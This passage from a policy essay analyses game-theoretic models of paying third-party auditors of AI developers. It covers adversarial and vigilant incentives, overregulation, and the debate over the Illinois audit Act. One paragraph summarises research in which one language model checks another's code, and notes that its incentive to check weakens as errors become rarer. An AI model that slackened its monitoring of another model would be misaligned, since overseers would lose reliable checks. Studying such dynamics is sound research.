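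A vigilant incentive pays every auditor g and takes it back if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. Both kinds of auditor keep the money when developers are always safe, but only the high-quality auditor keeps it when developers are selectively safe. The square in the middle row is harder to interpret, and Bova and colleagues do not explain it. It would make sense if the auditor checked both rivals and kept the payment only by catching both.

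According to their appendix, a payment of 2 makes high quality worthwhile even when developers are always unsafe, which does not quite fit that formula. The claim is true if the auditor keeps the payment with probability p_h (2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2), but false if the probability is p_h² (2 × 0.36 − 1 = −0.28). Either the printed table or the calculation behind the appendix seems to be wrong. The main example is not affected, because at a payment of 1.2 high quality loses money against such developers under either probability.

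A flat payment of g, which the auditor keeps whatever happens, would not change the incentive to choose low quality. A high-quality auditor would earn g − 1 and a low-quality one g, so low quality would still be more profitable by 1.

### Why adversarial incentives fail

Adversarial incentives seem economical because the government pays auditors only when they find something. They also seem to give auditors a strong reason to buy better tools.

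Backward induction, which means working backwards from the last move, shows why the incentive fails. Developers move last, and in the example they are safe under a high-quality auditor and unsafe under a low-quality one. An auditor that foresees this knows that if it invests, its clients will be safe, so it will catch nobody and lose 1. If it does not invest, its clients will be unsafe, but it will still catch nobody and will break even. It therefore does not invest, and developers stay unsafe. Raising g makes no difference, because the auditor collects no payment in either case. If low-quality auditors could occasionally catch a violation, the incentive would do harm, because only they would have violations to find.

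In the main example, the payment is also too small to cover the cost of auditing. Even when every developer is unsafe, the expected reward is 0.72 and the cost is 1. A payment above 1.67 would cover the cost and could produce periods of good auditing. But developers would respond by becoming safe, the rewards would dwindle and auditors would cut back. Bova and colleagues worry that such auditors would miss the risks of new AI capabilities while giving a false impression of safety, and compare them to the credit rating agencies before the 2007–8 financial crisis.

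They also object on practical grounds to paying auditors for each violation found. An auditor paid this way may exaggerate or invent violations, especially when its clients are careful and commit few real ones. Hostility between auditors and companies could make it harder to agree on what the risks are. A government could also create an adversarial incentive accidentally, for instance through a reputation system that gives the best ratings, and therefore the best contracts, to auditors who expose the most violations.

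Bug bounties, the rewards that software companies offer to outsiders who report security flaws, work well even though they resemble payments to auditors. The company itself offers the reward, and after a report it usually only has to spend time fixing the flaw. Bova and colleagues expect that the problem would appear if a regulator began punishing companies based on such reports.

### Why vigilant incentives work

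With a vigilant incentive, an auditor that invests in quality keeps its payment, g, because its clients behave. It earns g − 1, where 1 is the extra cost of quality. An auditor that does not invest has unsafe clients, misses their violations and earns nothing. Investing is therefore worthwhile whenever g is greater than 1. If low-quality auditors catch some violations, they sometimes keep the payment too, so g has to be a little larger. For example, if their detection rate is 0.3, g must exceed about 1.1.

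The vigilant scheme's advantage over the adversarial one comes only from the last row of the auditors' table, where developers are selectively safe. There, choosing high quality raises an auditor's payoff under the vigilant scheme but lowers it under the adversarial one. When developers are always safe, choosing high quality lowers the payoff by 1 under either scheme. When they are always unsafe, the vigilant scheme gives auditors less reason to choose high quality than the adversarial scheme does.

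### How the behaviour spreads

Backward induction suits auditors and developers who can foresee each other's moves. Bova and colleagues also examine what happens when auditors and developers learn by imitation, using the same evolutionary method as Han and colleagues. From time to time, one of the 50 auditors or 50 developers compares its earnings with those of a random peer and copies the peer's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the peer earns and β measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. The probability is 50% when both earn the same, and Bova and colleagues set β so that it is about 90% when the peer earns one standard deviation more.

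Auditors and developers randomly try other strategies so rarely that each new strategy either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next appears. So at almost any moment, everyone within each group is using the same strategy. With two strategies for auditors and three for developers, there are six possible states, and the result is again the long-run share of time spent in each.

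Suppose the government pays a vigilant incentive of 1.2, and at the start all auditors are low-quality and all developers are always unsafe. An auditor that tries high quality loses 0.57, so no other auditor copies it. A developer that tries to be always safe loses the race. But a developer that becomes selectively safe earns the same as the others, because under low-quality auditors it is just as unsafe as they are. Its strategy can therefore spread through the population by luck, which happens about once in 50 attempts.

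Once developers are selectively safe, an auditor that invests earns 0.2 while the others earn nothing. Other auditors copy it, and developers respond by working safely. The industry spends far more time in this state than it would under adversarial incentives, but the state does not last. Selectively safe developers earn no more than always-safe ones under good auditors, so always-safe developers can replace them by chance. Auditors then have no violations to miss, so one that stops investing keeps the full 1.2, and others soon copy it. Once only poor auditors are left, an unsafe developer beats its safe rivals, and unsafe work returns.

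Adversarial incentives stop this cycle early. When developers are selectively safe, an auditor that invests loses 1, so nobody copies it and the industry keeps low-quality auditors and unsafe developers almost permanently.

### Changing the assumptions

Vigilant incentives work less well with ten developers than with 50. Chance then has more influence over which strategies spread, developers behave more erratically, and fewer auditors invest in the dilemma zone, where society needs them. This is a serious limitation because there are probably closer to ten frontier developers. Reducing the number of auditors to ten has no effect, but the model leaves out competition between auditors. Bova and colleagues expect that with competition included, a market with few auditors would produce fewer good ones.

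When the same budget was split between the two kinds of incentive, the scheme still worked with 10% in adversarial payments, though slightly less well, but failed with 20%. The payoff table suggests that the vigilant payment became too small. Out of a total payment of 1.2, raising the adversarial share from 10% to 20% cuts the vigilant part from 1.08, which covers the cost of quality, to 0.96, which does not. If so, adversarial payments are not harmful in themselves, and a government with a larger budget could add some without making the scheme fail.

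Payments to auditors work better when combined with fines for auditors whose negligence contributes to a disaster. A fine of 5, about four times the payment, eliminates low-quality auditing except where disasters are very unlikely. But auditors who did their best must rarely be fined, or nobody will want to be an auditor.

Good auditing becomes normal if high quality costs nothing extra, but the scheme fails if high quality costs more than the payment. The scheme also works less well when auditors and developers learn more slowly, because they then respond less reliably to what pays them more.

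### If developers cannot judge their auditor

All of these checks assume that developers know how good their auditor is. Inspection games, an older family of models first used to study arms control, usually don't assume this. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) describes the simplest version, in which an inspector decides whether to inspect and an individual decides whether to break the rules, without either seeing the other's choice. Nobody offends if the inspector always inspects, which makes inspecting a waste of money, but everyone offends if the inspector never does. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act unpredictably.

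The share of people who offend then equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a catch, as *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) explains. A heavier fine for offenders does not change this share, because it only lets inspectors inspect less often. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that this paradox can disappear in finite populations, where chance may eliminate offending altogether and very heavy fines make that more likely.

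Applied to AI auditors, the formula makes adversarial incentives look much better. An auditor spends 1 on quality and collects g from an unsafe developer with probability 0.6, so the share of unsafe developers would be 1/(0.6g), which is 83% with a payment of 2 but only 17% with a payment of 10. Larger payments reduce violations, but some always remain because auditors need them to cover their costs. Vigilant incentives would lose their advantage, because no developer could become careful in response to a good auditor. Bova and colleagues' recommendation thus depends on developers knowing whether their auditor is good when the government does not. This is plausible for a company that deals with its auditor every week, but less so for one that must choose its safety practices before it knows who will audit them.

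Inspection games come closer to Bova and colleagues' result when the inspector moves first. In this case, Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, found that a stronger incentive to enforce the law leads to more offending. By contrast, Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that rewarding enforcers for success was better than penalising them for weak enforcement, according to *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*. That paper recommends balancing these rewards and penalties, and finds that punishing wrongful arrests reduces false accusations but increases crime. Bova and colleagues' model cannot show this trade-off because its auditors never accuse a safe developer.

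The same tension arises when one AI system audits another. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model to write code and a second to find its errors. In the paper's analysis, heavier penalties for bad code also weaken the second model's incentive to check, because there are fewer errors to find. Adjusting the rewards throughout training cut the share of tasks with a wrong solution from 62% to 29%, partly because the first model more often declined to answer. Fixed rewards left the share at about 60%. Each result comes from a single run.

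### What the government has to find out

Vigilant incentives require a government that can discover violations its auditors missed. The preprint notes that this calls for a separate institution to monitor AI companies. In the model, the government later catches every violation the auditors missed, although even the best auditors catch only 60% beforehand.

The payment has to rise quickly as the government gets worse at discovering violations that auditors miss. If it discovers a fraction d of them, a careless auditor with unsafe clients keeps an average of g(1 − d), while a careful one earns g − 1, where g is the payment and 1 is the extra cost of quality. Investing in quality is therefore worthwhile only if g exceeds 1/d. A government that discovers half of the missed violations must pay more than twice the extra cost of quality, and one that discovers a tenth must pay more than ten times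 that cost. With a payment of 1.2, it would have to discover more than five out of six.

Accidents will reveal some violations without any special effort. But if disasters were the only evidence, the government would detect no more than the share of unsafe projects that end in one. A payment of about 1.7 would be enough if the risk of disaster were 0.6, but it would have to exceed 10 if the risk were 0.1. The evidence would also arrive only after the harm that the auditor should have prevented. For rare catastrophes, the scheme therefore needs inspectors, incident reports or whistleblowers to expose unsafe work before a disaster happens.

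### Whether auditors would accept the terms

Auditors also have to be willing to work on these terms. When developers are always unsafe, even a high-quality auditor keeps its payment only 36% of the time, according to the printed table, and makes a loss on average. Bova and colleagues concede that it would be odd to start a business that one missed violation could ruin. They avoid this problem in their model by assuming that low-quality auditors, who break even, are as willing to stay as to leave. In practice, a government might have to pay auditors extra just to enter the market, on top of a payment for every audited developer, including those that were never going to do anything wrong.

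Developers may also outbid the government by rewarding auditors for being careless. The model leaves out such collusion, but under its assumptions the incentive could be strong. With a prize worth 100 per round, a safe developer with a safe rival earns 49 after paying for its safety work. If it could persuade its auditor to be careless while its rival stayed safe, it would earn 60. The difference of 11 is about nine times what the government pays the auditor to be careful.

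## When payments to auditors cause overregulation

The vigilant incentive pays every auditor and takes the money back from those who missed a violation. In the model by Bova and colleagues, it can make developers more careful than society would like in two ways. If auditors catch too many unsafe developers, they deter developers from rushing even when rushing would be worth the risk. If the government pays auditors too much, thorough auditing stays profitable even among developers it cannot deter, and auditors then slow down companies that society would prefer to leave alone.

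As in the original race, "society" consists only of the developers, so overregulation in the model means that auditing reduces their combined gains.

### How a high detection rate deters worthwhile haste

The return to haste is (1 − p_r)s, a developer's chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by its speed advantage. Two hasty developers without an effective auditor earn (1 − p_r)s times as much as two careful ones, so society prefers haste whenever this product is above 1.

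Developers use a different threshold, which depends on their auditor. Bova and colleagues plot it for several detection rates without printing a formula, but one follows from their payoffs once the missing s is restored. Suppose that all auditors are high-quality and slow the developers they catch to half the safe speed. Added up over a safe and an unsafe rival, a safe developer's gains are

1/2 + 2p_h/3,

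and an unsafe developer's gains are

(1 − p_r)s × (1.5 − p_h − p_h²/2) + p_h/3 + p_h²/6.

Safety is risk-dominant when the first sum is larger, which means that

**(1 − p_r)s < K, where K = (0.5 + p_h/3 − p_h²/6) / (1.5 − p_h − p_h²/2).**

Developers therefore hurry when the return to haste is above K, but hurrying is better for society when the return is above 1. For several detection rates, the table gives K and the disaster risk above which developers choose safety.

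| Detection rate p_h | K | Developers choose safety above (s = 1.5) | Developers choose safety above (s = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 0.65 | about 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.74 | any risk | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 3.41 | any risk | 0.15 |
| *Society's threshold* | *1* | *0.33* | *0.75* |

Better detection at first brings developers' choices closer to what society wants, because it makes a hasty developer less likely to take the whole prize from a careful rival. At a detection rate of about 0.65, the developers' threshold matches society's at every speed, and above that rate auditors deter too much.

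At a speed advantage of 4 and a detection rate of 0.8, developers work safely at risks between 0.57 and 0.75, where society would prefer them to hurry. At a risk of 0.6, two hasty developers without an effective auditor would each earn 0.8 of B/W, the prize per round at the safe pace. With the auditor, safe developers earn an average of 0.52 against an even mix of rivals and hasty developers earn 0.49, so developers come to work safely. Two safe developers then earn only 0.5 each, over a third less than two hasty developers would earn without the auditor. At a speed advantage of 1.5, the same auditor would make developers work safely even if haste carried no risk.

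Bova and colleagues put the best detection rate slightly lower, at around 0.6. Their footnote about two unsafe developers caught together may explain the difference. If such a pair earns nothing, K reaches 1 at a detection rate of about 0.61.

Auditors who test frontier models are unlikely to catch too many flaws at present. Bova and colleagues expect high detection rates to be hard to achieve with new technology, and recommend encouraging the highest rate possible. High rates seem more plausible in an audit like the one in Illinois, which compares a company's conduct with its own published rules.

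### How the penalty changes the best detection rate

What matters to a developer is both how likely the auditor is to catch it and what happens next. The penalty is harshest at φ = 0, which bars a caught developer from the race, and mildest at φ = 1, which only takes away its speed advantage. Solving for the detection rate at which K equals 1 gives

**best p_h = √(6 + 2φ) − 2.**

Overregulation begins at a detection rate of 0.45 if auditors bar the developers they catch from the race, 0.65 if they slow them to half the safe speed, and 0.83 if they slow them only to the safe speed. A government with very good auditors can therefore avoid overregulation by punishing less harshly. At a detection rate of 0.8 and a speed advantage of 4, slowing caught developers to the safe speed instead of half of it raises the risk above which developers choose safety from 0.57 to 0.78, close to society's threshold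 of 0.75. Barring caught developers would cause too much caution even at a detection rate of 0.6, because developers would then choose safety at any risk above 0.62.

Bova and colleagues prefer φ = 0.5 as a compromise. Harsher penalties let auditing do some good at the lower detection rates they consider realistic, but they doubt that a government could bar a powerful company from its own market. Their example is Microsoft, which still operates in the same markets after antitrust proceedings. They would keep the option of a shutdown for truly reckless behaviour. In other cases, they suggest making the developer follow past and present safety guidelines, which would slow it down but leave it a chance to catch up.

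American laws and bills fit this scale only loosely. A company that breaks the Illinois Act pays a fine that is small compared with its revenue and can otherwise continue at full speed. By the model's logic, the Act is therefore more likely to deter too little than too much. The emergency suspension in the proposed FRONTIER Act is much closer to φ = 0, though the government could use it only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

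In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found a similar result for penalties, using an earlier model that had no auditors. Careful developers could slow down hasty rivals by giving up some of their own speed, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. This punishment suppressed beneficial haste in the innovation zone only when it was highly efficient. For example, if a careful developer gives up 0.3 of its speed to reduce its rival's by 1, the hasty developer falls from 1.5 to 0.5, while the careful one continues at 0.7 and wins.

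Han and colleagues also modeled rewards, in which careful developers help each other work faster. These rewards did not cause overregulation, but in the dilemma zone they usually reduced unsafe work less than punishment did. The researchers concluded that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows the risk, and that punishment may be better when the risk is clearly high.

### Whether a government can control the detection rate

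A government that wanted a detection rate of 0.65 would first have to measure the current rate. Bova and colleagues suggest estimating how reliable existing audits of advanced AI are in related sectors, but they worry that a government may learn too late whether its scheme was a good idea. If the rate is far too low, more money might not raise it, because the necessary tests may not exist. If the rate is too high, auditors could examine fewer cases, as airline security does with spot checks. Spot checks are not always appropriate for AI, so Bova and colleagues also suggest lighter penalties, provided that developers still correct whatever the auditor found.

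Successful auditing can also change what auditors look for. When auditing deters serious violations, incidents become rare and smaller departures from good practice stand out more. The public may then demand stricter standards, and regulators may judge auditors by how many minor faults they find. Bova and colleagues consider counting minor faults a reasonable way to compare auditors if the methods that find them also detect serious risks. Otherwise, developers could face more and more demands that do little to prevent a disaster.

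The detection rate also changes as AI systems improve. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests that look for dangerous abilities in AI systems. An evaluator treats the most dangerous ability shown in any test as a lower limit on what the system can do. If tests are equally sensitive at all levels of danger, the probability of detecting that a system has crossed a danger threshold is 1 − e^(−rx), where r is the sensitivity of the tests and x is how far the system has moved past the threshold. This probability is zero at the threshold and rises as the system moves past it. With r = 1, it reaches 60% when x is about 0.9 and 80% at about 1.6. Doubling r halves both distances.

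Detecting a dangerous ability and detecting skipped safety work are different tasks, but an auditor's success at either probably depends on how severe the problem is. Assuming one fixed detection rate for a whole industry is therefore a considerable simplification.

Both models also leave out false alarms. In the capability model, for instance, tests can understate a system's danger but never overstate it. Real auditors will sometimes accuse a safe developer, and slowing a developer that has taken every precaution is a loss to society at any level of risk.

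### How a large payment keeps auditors where they do no good

Suppose the speed advantage is 4 and the disaster risk is 0.5. The return to haste is then 2, well above K, which is 0.89 for auditors who catch 60% of unsafe developers. Developers therefore hurry whatever their auditor does, and this is better for society. A thorough auditor cannot deter them but still catches some and slows them down. When both developers hurry, thorough auditing cuts what each earns from 1.0 to 0.7 times B/W, a 30% loss.

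When the payment is modest, overregulation mostly corrects itself. At a payment of 1.2, the figure in the main example, auditors lose money by thoroughly auditing unsafe developers, so they stop investing in it and developers continue at full speed. With a larger payment, thorough auditing covers its cost even when developers ignore it.

The exact limit is uncertain because the paper's payoff table and appendix disagree about how often such an auditor keeps its payment. At a detection rate p_h of 0.6, the table implies that staying thorough becomes profitable when the payment exceeds 1/p_h², or about 2.8. On the reading that fits the appendix, the threshold is 1/p_h, or about 1.7. To be sure of avoiding this kind of overregulation, a government would have to pay less than about 1.7.

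The payment would also have to be more than 1, or auditors would not invest even where they can deter unsafe work. Bova and colleagues find that average welfare jumps once the payment passes 1 and declines when the payment becomes too large. But a payment near the bottom of this range gives auditors no reason to be thorough while developers are always unsafe, so a market in the dilemma zone takes longer to become safe.

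The range of acceptable payments shrinks as auditors improve. At a detection rate of 0.8, it runs from 1 to only 1.25, or to 1.56 if the printed table is right. If the government discovers only half of the violations that auditors missed, both ends of the range double, because a careless auditor then keeps its payment more often. The government therefore has to know how good its auditors and its own monitoring are before it can choose a safe payment.

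Other measures that encourage thorough auditing, such as making it cheaper or fining negligent auditors after a disaster, can also cause overregulation. With a fine of 5 and a disaster risk of 0.5, an auditor with unsafe clients can expect to lose 2.5 by being careless, more than the 1 it saves. Auditors will therefore be thorough even if the speed advantage is 4 and society would prefer haste.

Bova and colleagues found that with only ten developers, there were fewer thorough auditors in the dilemma zone and more where risks were low than with a larger number of developers. A government that pays auditors in a concentrated industry may therefore get more overregulation and less safety for the same money.

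### The language-model illustration

Bova and colleagues apply their model to large language models such as GPT-4, in what they call a purely illustrative example. The disaster is widespread misinformation, which they say one might consider likely, "although perhaps not above 50%". They also find it hard to imagine that progress would have been as fast if companies could not have released a model until it stopped confidently making things up. They therefore suppose that estimates of the risk centre on 50% and estimates of the speed advantage on 4.

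At those values, society prefers safety only if the risk is above 75%. Most plausible combinations are outside the dilemma zone, so Bova and colleagues conclude that auditing would mainly bring overregulation. They do not say how widely the estimates vary. If the speed advantage were exactly 4 and the risk had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the probability that society prefers safety would be about 11%.

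The result depends heavily on the speed advantage. If it were 2, society's threshold would be 50%, and at that level of risk society would do equally well with or without a safety requirement. If it were 1.5, a risk of 50% would be well inside the dilemma zone. The value of 4 comes from imagining a very demanding rule, under which companies must solve a hard research problem before they release anything. Abolishing a yearly audit that does not delay releases, as in Illinois, would save a developer far less time.

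Speed and risk may also be related. Bova and colleagues note a popular view that faster progress is riskier, and find that this assumption puts many more cases in the dilemma zone, which strengthens the argument for auditing. They also mention the opposing view that safety work is more effective when the technology is closer, in which case the risk might hardly change with speed.

The example is also dated. The 2023 preprint used the same numbers for GPT-3, and the 2024 article changed only the model's name. An estimate of the danger from misinformation is also of little use for judging the catastrophic risks that motivated today's audit laws.

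Even if the numbers were right, the harm would be small under the payments Bova and colleagues recommend. At a payment of 1.2, few auditors would invest in catching developers they could not deter, so developers would lose little speed. The plots in their paper show only a slight loss of welfare outside the dilemma zone. The mandate would mostly waste money, since developers would have to hire auditors who do nothing useful.

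### Private auditors compared with a state regulator

A government could also check developers itself. Bova and colleagues compare private auditors on vigilant incentives with a state regulator that also catches 60% of unsafe developers but is always thorough. The state regulator does better in the dilemma zone because it has no spells of careless auditing. According to the paper, it deters all unsafe work there, although the formula for K implies that unsafe work would remain in a narrow strip of the zone, from a risk of 0.33 to 0.41 at a speed advantage of 1.5.

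Outside the dilemma zone, the state regulator does much worse than private auditors. It keeps catching and slowing hasty developers where society would prefer haste, while private auditors lose money and stop investing. Bova and colleagues call this withdrawal a failsafe and conclude that private auditors are a much better option for a government that does not know the risk.

The size of the difference depends on which cases the comparison includes. Bova and colleagues average welfare over all speed advantages from 1 to 5 and all risks from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. About 60% of these cases are in the innovation zone and 27% are in the dilemma zone. The stakes are also larger in the innovation zone, where developers earn the most when risk is low and speed is high, as Han and colleagues found in the original race. In the dilemma zone, a state regulator can raise a developer's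 gains by at most 0.33 of B/W. In the innovation zone, it lowers them by 0.84 of B/W when the speed advantage is 5 and there is no risk.

If all developers use whichever strategy is risk-dominant, the payoff formulas give a rough estimate of a state regulator's total effect. Averaged over all the cases, the regulator adds about 0.04 of B/W per developer in the dilemma zone and removes about 0.20 in the innovation zone. If the speed advantage is never more than 2, it adds about 0.07 and removes about 0.05, so even a completely rigid regulator does slightly more good than harm. The case against state regulation in this model therefore depends on assuming that skipping safety work often makes developers several times as fast.

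The failsafe also works well only near the best detection rate. Private auditors give up where they cannot deter developers, even if society does not prefer haste there. If they catch only 30% of unsafe developers, K is 0.51. At a speed advantage of 1.5, they fail to deter unsafe work at any risk below 0.66, and at a payment of 1.2 they stop trying. This would leave most of the dilemma zone, which runs from 0.33 to 0.78, without effective auditing. A state regulator with the same detection rate would also fail to deter developers there, but it would still catch some of them.

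Bova and colleagues also argue, separately from their model, that companies would find it harder to corrupt many private auditors than one public agency. That advantage requires many auditors, and few firms may qualify at first under rules like those in Illinois. They do not recommend replacing the state with private auditors. Under vigilant incentives, the government has to monitor developers closely enough to find what the auditors missed, and a government that can do that could also act against the developers directly.

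### If the state regulator can adjust its effort

In this comparison, private auditors can choose to be careless when thoroughness isn't profitable, but the state regulator is always thorough, regardless of the cost or the results. Real agencies have budgets and priorities, and they can decide to inspect some companies less.

In other models, regulators choose whether to enforce the rules, and they tend to do too little. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users, AI developers and regulators, who may be public bodies or private firms. Regulators receive funding whenever users adopt an AI system, whether or not they have enforced the rules. Enforcement costs them money and brings them nothing, so they are always better off neglecting it, even if developers face heavier penalties.

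Paying regulators for each unsafe developer they catch helped when AI was not too risky for users. But the reward disappears as developers become safe, a weakness it shares with adversarial incentives. Alalawi and colleagues also let users refuse AI systems whose regulator had a bad reputation, so that careless regulators lost their funding. This made regulation effective as long as it was not too expensive.

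A state regulator of this kind would cause less overregulation than the one in the comparison, but in the dilemma zone it would also leave more unsafe developers alone. It would then have much the same strengths and weaknesses as private auditors. The model does not show which would do better if both could adjust.

A regulator that can adjust how much it regulates may not do so for the right reasons. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), government regulators became less active as regulation became more expensive for them, and more active when inaction would damage their reputation more. A higher market return did not affect their choice. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models checks on whether companies have removed people's data from their AI systems, and its auditor weighs the expected revenue from fines against the cost of auditing. If releasing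 products sooner became more valuable to society, neither kind of regulator would do less in response. A regulator that fears blame for a disaster, and gets no credit for products that arrive sooner, could overregulate even though it is free to do less.

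## The case against requiring audits

The groups that opposed the Illinois Act in 2026 mostly objected that nobody was qualified to do the audits, that small companies would suffer most, and that every state might soon demand its own version. Few argued that moving fast might be worth the risks, as it can be in the race model. There is also an older suspicion that auditors and large companies promote such rules because they profit from them.

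### Auditors and standards that do not yet exist

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked the governor to veto the bill in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026). It objected that AI auditors have no recognised certification, licensing or oversight, so the audits could become "process for process's sake". CCIA recommended that Illinois first find out, through a feasibility study like Virginia's, whether credible auditors exist and which standards they would apply.

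Bos (2026), vice president of NetChoice, another trade group, went further in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. She told legislators that developers would risk penalties of up to $3 million unless they hired auditors to apply standards, when neither the auditors nor the standards exist. She also considered the bill's terms too vague to audit. Developers may not impose an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophe, but she argued that if auditors cannot tell whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance is reasonable, their audits would be only for show.

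Legislators had already answered some of these complaints. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, objected in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Legislators then amended the bill to specify who could audit and what an audit should include, and moved the effective deadline from 2027 to 2028. Curran became a co-sponsor, according to the magazine Governing, though he still called the bill a work in progress. TechNet, a third trade group, still objected that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

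The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives the best reply. Auditors and developers have until 2028 to prepare, and the mandate should encourage people to develop the missing methods by guaranteeing them customers. Auditors can also check a developer against its own framework without agreement on how to measure a model's safety or what risk is reasonable.

The problem with this reply is that a company that promises little can easily pass. The NYU center cites a developer's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", which is true whether or not the developer ever asks anyone. Audits could make this worse, because a company that makes precise promises gives its auditor more to find fault with. The center therefore wants other states to set standards for what a framework must contain. Auditors would then have to judge whether safeguards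 are adequate, and the lack of agreed methods for doing so would again be a problem.

In a Chicago Tribune column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) support the Act but agree that it "describes a profession that does not exist". Like Latham & Watkins, they find that neither accounting firms nor specialised AI laboratories are ready for the work. They add that many laboratories have research ties to the developers. They say the Act forbids such ties, but its ban covers only financial interests.

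The Malackowskis do not consider this a flaw in the law, because professions have formed around new technologies before. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, grew out of a laboratory that an insurance investigator opened in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, which were causing fires. This history gives the Act less support than they suggest. In their account, a profession forms after somebody finds a way to measure the danger, but Illinois has called for the profession first. The securities laws of the 1930s are a closer precedent, but by then accountants had been auditing company books for decades.

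### Rules that go out of date

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, reviews the California, New York and Illinois laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Disclosure holds a developer to its own commitments and lets it change its methods when a better test appears. A law that told auditors which tests to run might still require those tests years after they stopped revealing anything useful.

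This is a strong argument against prescribing audit methods, but Illinois doesn't prescribe any. Its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which can change without a new law. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Act to federal securities laws, because the Act requires disclosure and does not empower the state to say which models are good or bad. Auditors then check whether the disclosures are true, so the audit can be seen as an addition to transparency rather than an alternative to it.

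The two complaints also conflict. The open wording that worries NetChoice and CCIA keeps the Illinois audit from becoming obsolete, and the precise standards they ask for would become outdated sooner. A legislature can reduce one problem only by accepting more of the other, at least until auditors agree on their methods.

### Whether audits protect large companies

Much of an audit's cost does not depend on the size of the company. A $3 million audit would take 0.006% of revenue from a developer with $50 billion a year and 0.6% from one with $500 million, and a developer with $5 million could not afford it. Requiring all three to be audited would protect the largest from competition. Schweikert reported that Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none. Bos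 argued that established companies can absorb the cost more easily and that spending on compliance takes money from research, including safety research.

Illinois exempts developers with $500 million in revenue or less from audits. Kudon objected that this would soon not be much money for an AI company, and that small companies that adapt other developers' models might also count as frontier developers. Such small companies would have other duties under the Act but would not need an auditor, so the first objection is more serious for audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites projections that the number of models above the Act's computing threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Not all of their developers will have enough revenue to need an audit, but some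 will be much smaller than today's leaders.

The Consumer Technology Association (2026) also objected that the bill does not distinguish models that pose a foreseeable risk of catastrophe from those that pose little risk. This objection comes closest to the formal case for overregulation, because in the race model a rule does harm when it applies to developers whose haste is not very dangerous, and a company with large revenue may not be dangerous.

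### How strict requirements can drive a provider out

Even a large company may leave a market if the requirements are strict enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build the model into their products. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

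The provider first chooses how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Their cost per unit of output is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the firm's own training and n is the provider's. The second term is the cost of accidents that more training could prevent. It falls as training increases, but by less and less. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's training is less relevant to a firm's business than the firm's own.

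The provider does too little safety training because the training benefits every firm, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees. To see what a minimum requirement would change, suppose there are ten firms, each wants a total safety level of 20, and a unit of training costs 1 for everyone. Let ρ be one half, so a provider level of x counts as √x for each firm. The provider gets its first unit free and recovers 40% of what its training saves the firms.

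| Provider's safety level | Its value to each firm | Training each firm adds | Total cost of training | Change in provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (its own choice) | 2 | 18 | 183 | 0 |
| 25 | 5 | 15 | 174 | −9 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 199 | −64 |
| 400 | 20 | 0 | 399 | −324 |

A requirement of 25 helps because the provider can do training once that ten firms would otherwise each do. This saves the firms 30 and costs the provider an extra 21. If the requirement is 100, the extra training costs more than it saves. A provider that had been earning 50 would lose 64 by complying, so it would leave the market and the firms would no longer have the model.

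The finished products are equally safe in all four rows, because the firms do less as the provider does more. In this example, a requirement on the provider makes the products safer only if it is set above 400. A requirement on the finished products increases safety as soon as it exceeds what the firms would otherwise choose, but if it is too strict, the firms may stop using the language model.

Tsoy assumes that enforcement is perfect and that audits have a fixed cost, which only the regulator pays. These assumptions leave out much of what the trade groups complain about. In the example, the best requirement saves 9 in total, so an audit that cost more than 9 would outweigh the benefit, whoever paid for it. If the provider paid, as developers do in Illinois, a less strict requirement would also be enough to make the provider leave the market.

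The model leaves out catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers from accidents. Including either could justify stricter requirements. The model also has only one provider, whose departure does more damage than it would if customers could switch to a rival. The model is therefore more relevant to audits for everyday faults, such as toxic or unqualified answers, than to the Illinois audit.

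### Why OpenAI supported the Illinois Act

OpenAI and Anthropic will have to pay for Illinois audits, yet both supported the bill. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, called the Act "a serious and balanced approach" in the Daily Herald article *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, by her colleague Lehane (2026), lists independent audits among the essential elements of a national standard. Supporters can take this as evidence that the burden is bearable, while sceptics may suspect that OpenAI expects the Act to hurt its rivals more.

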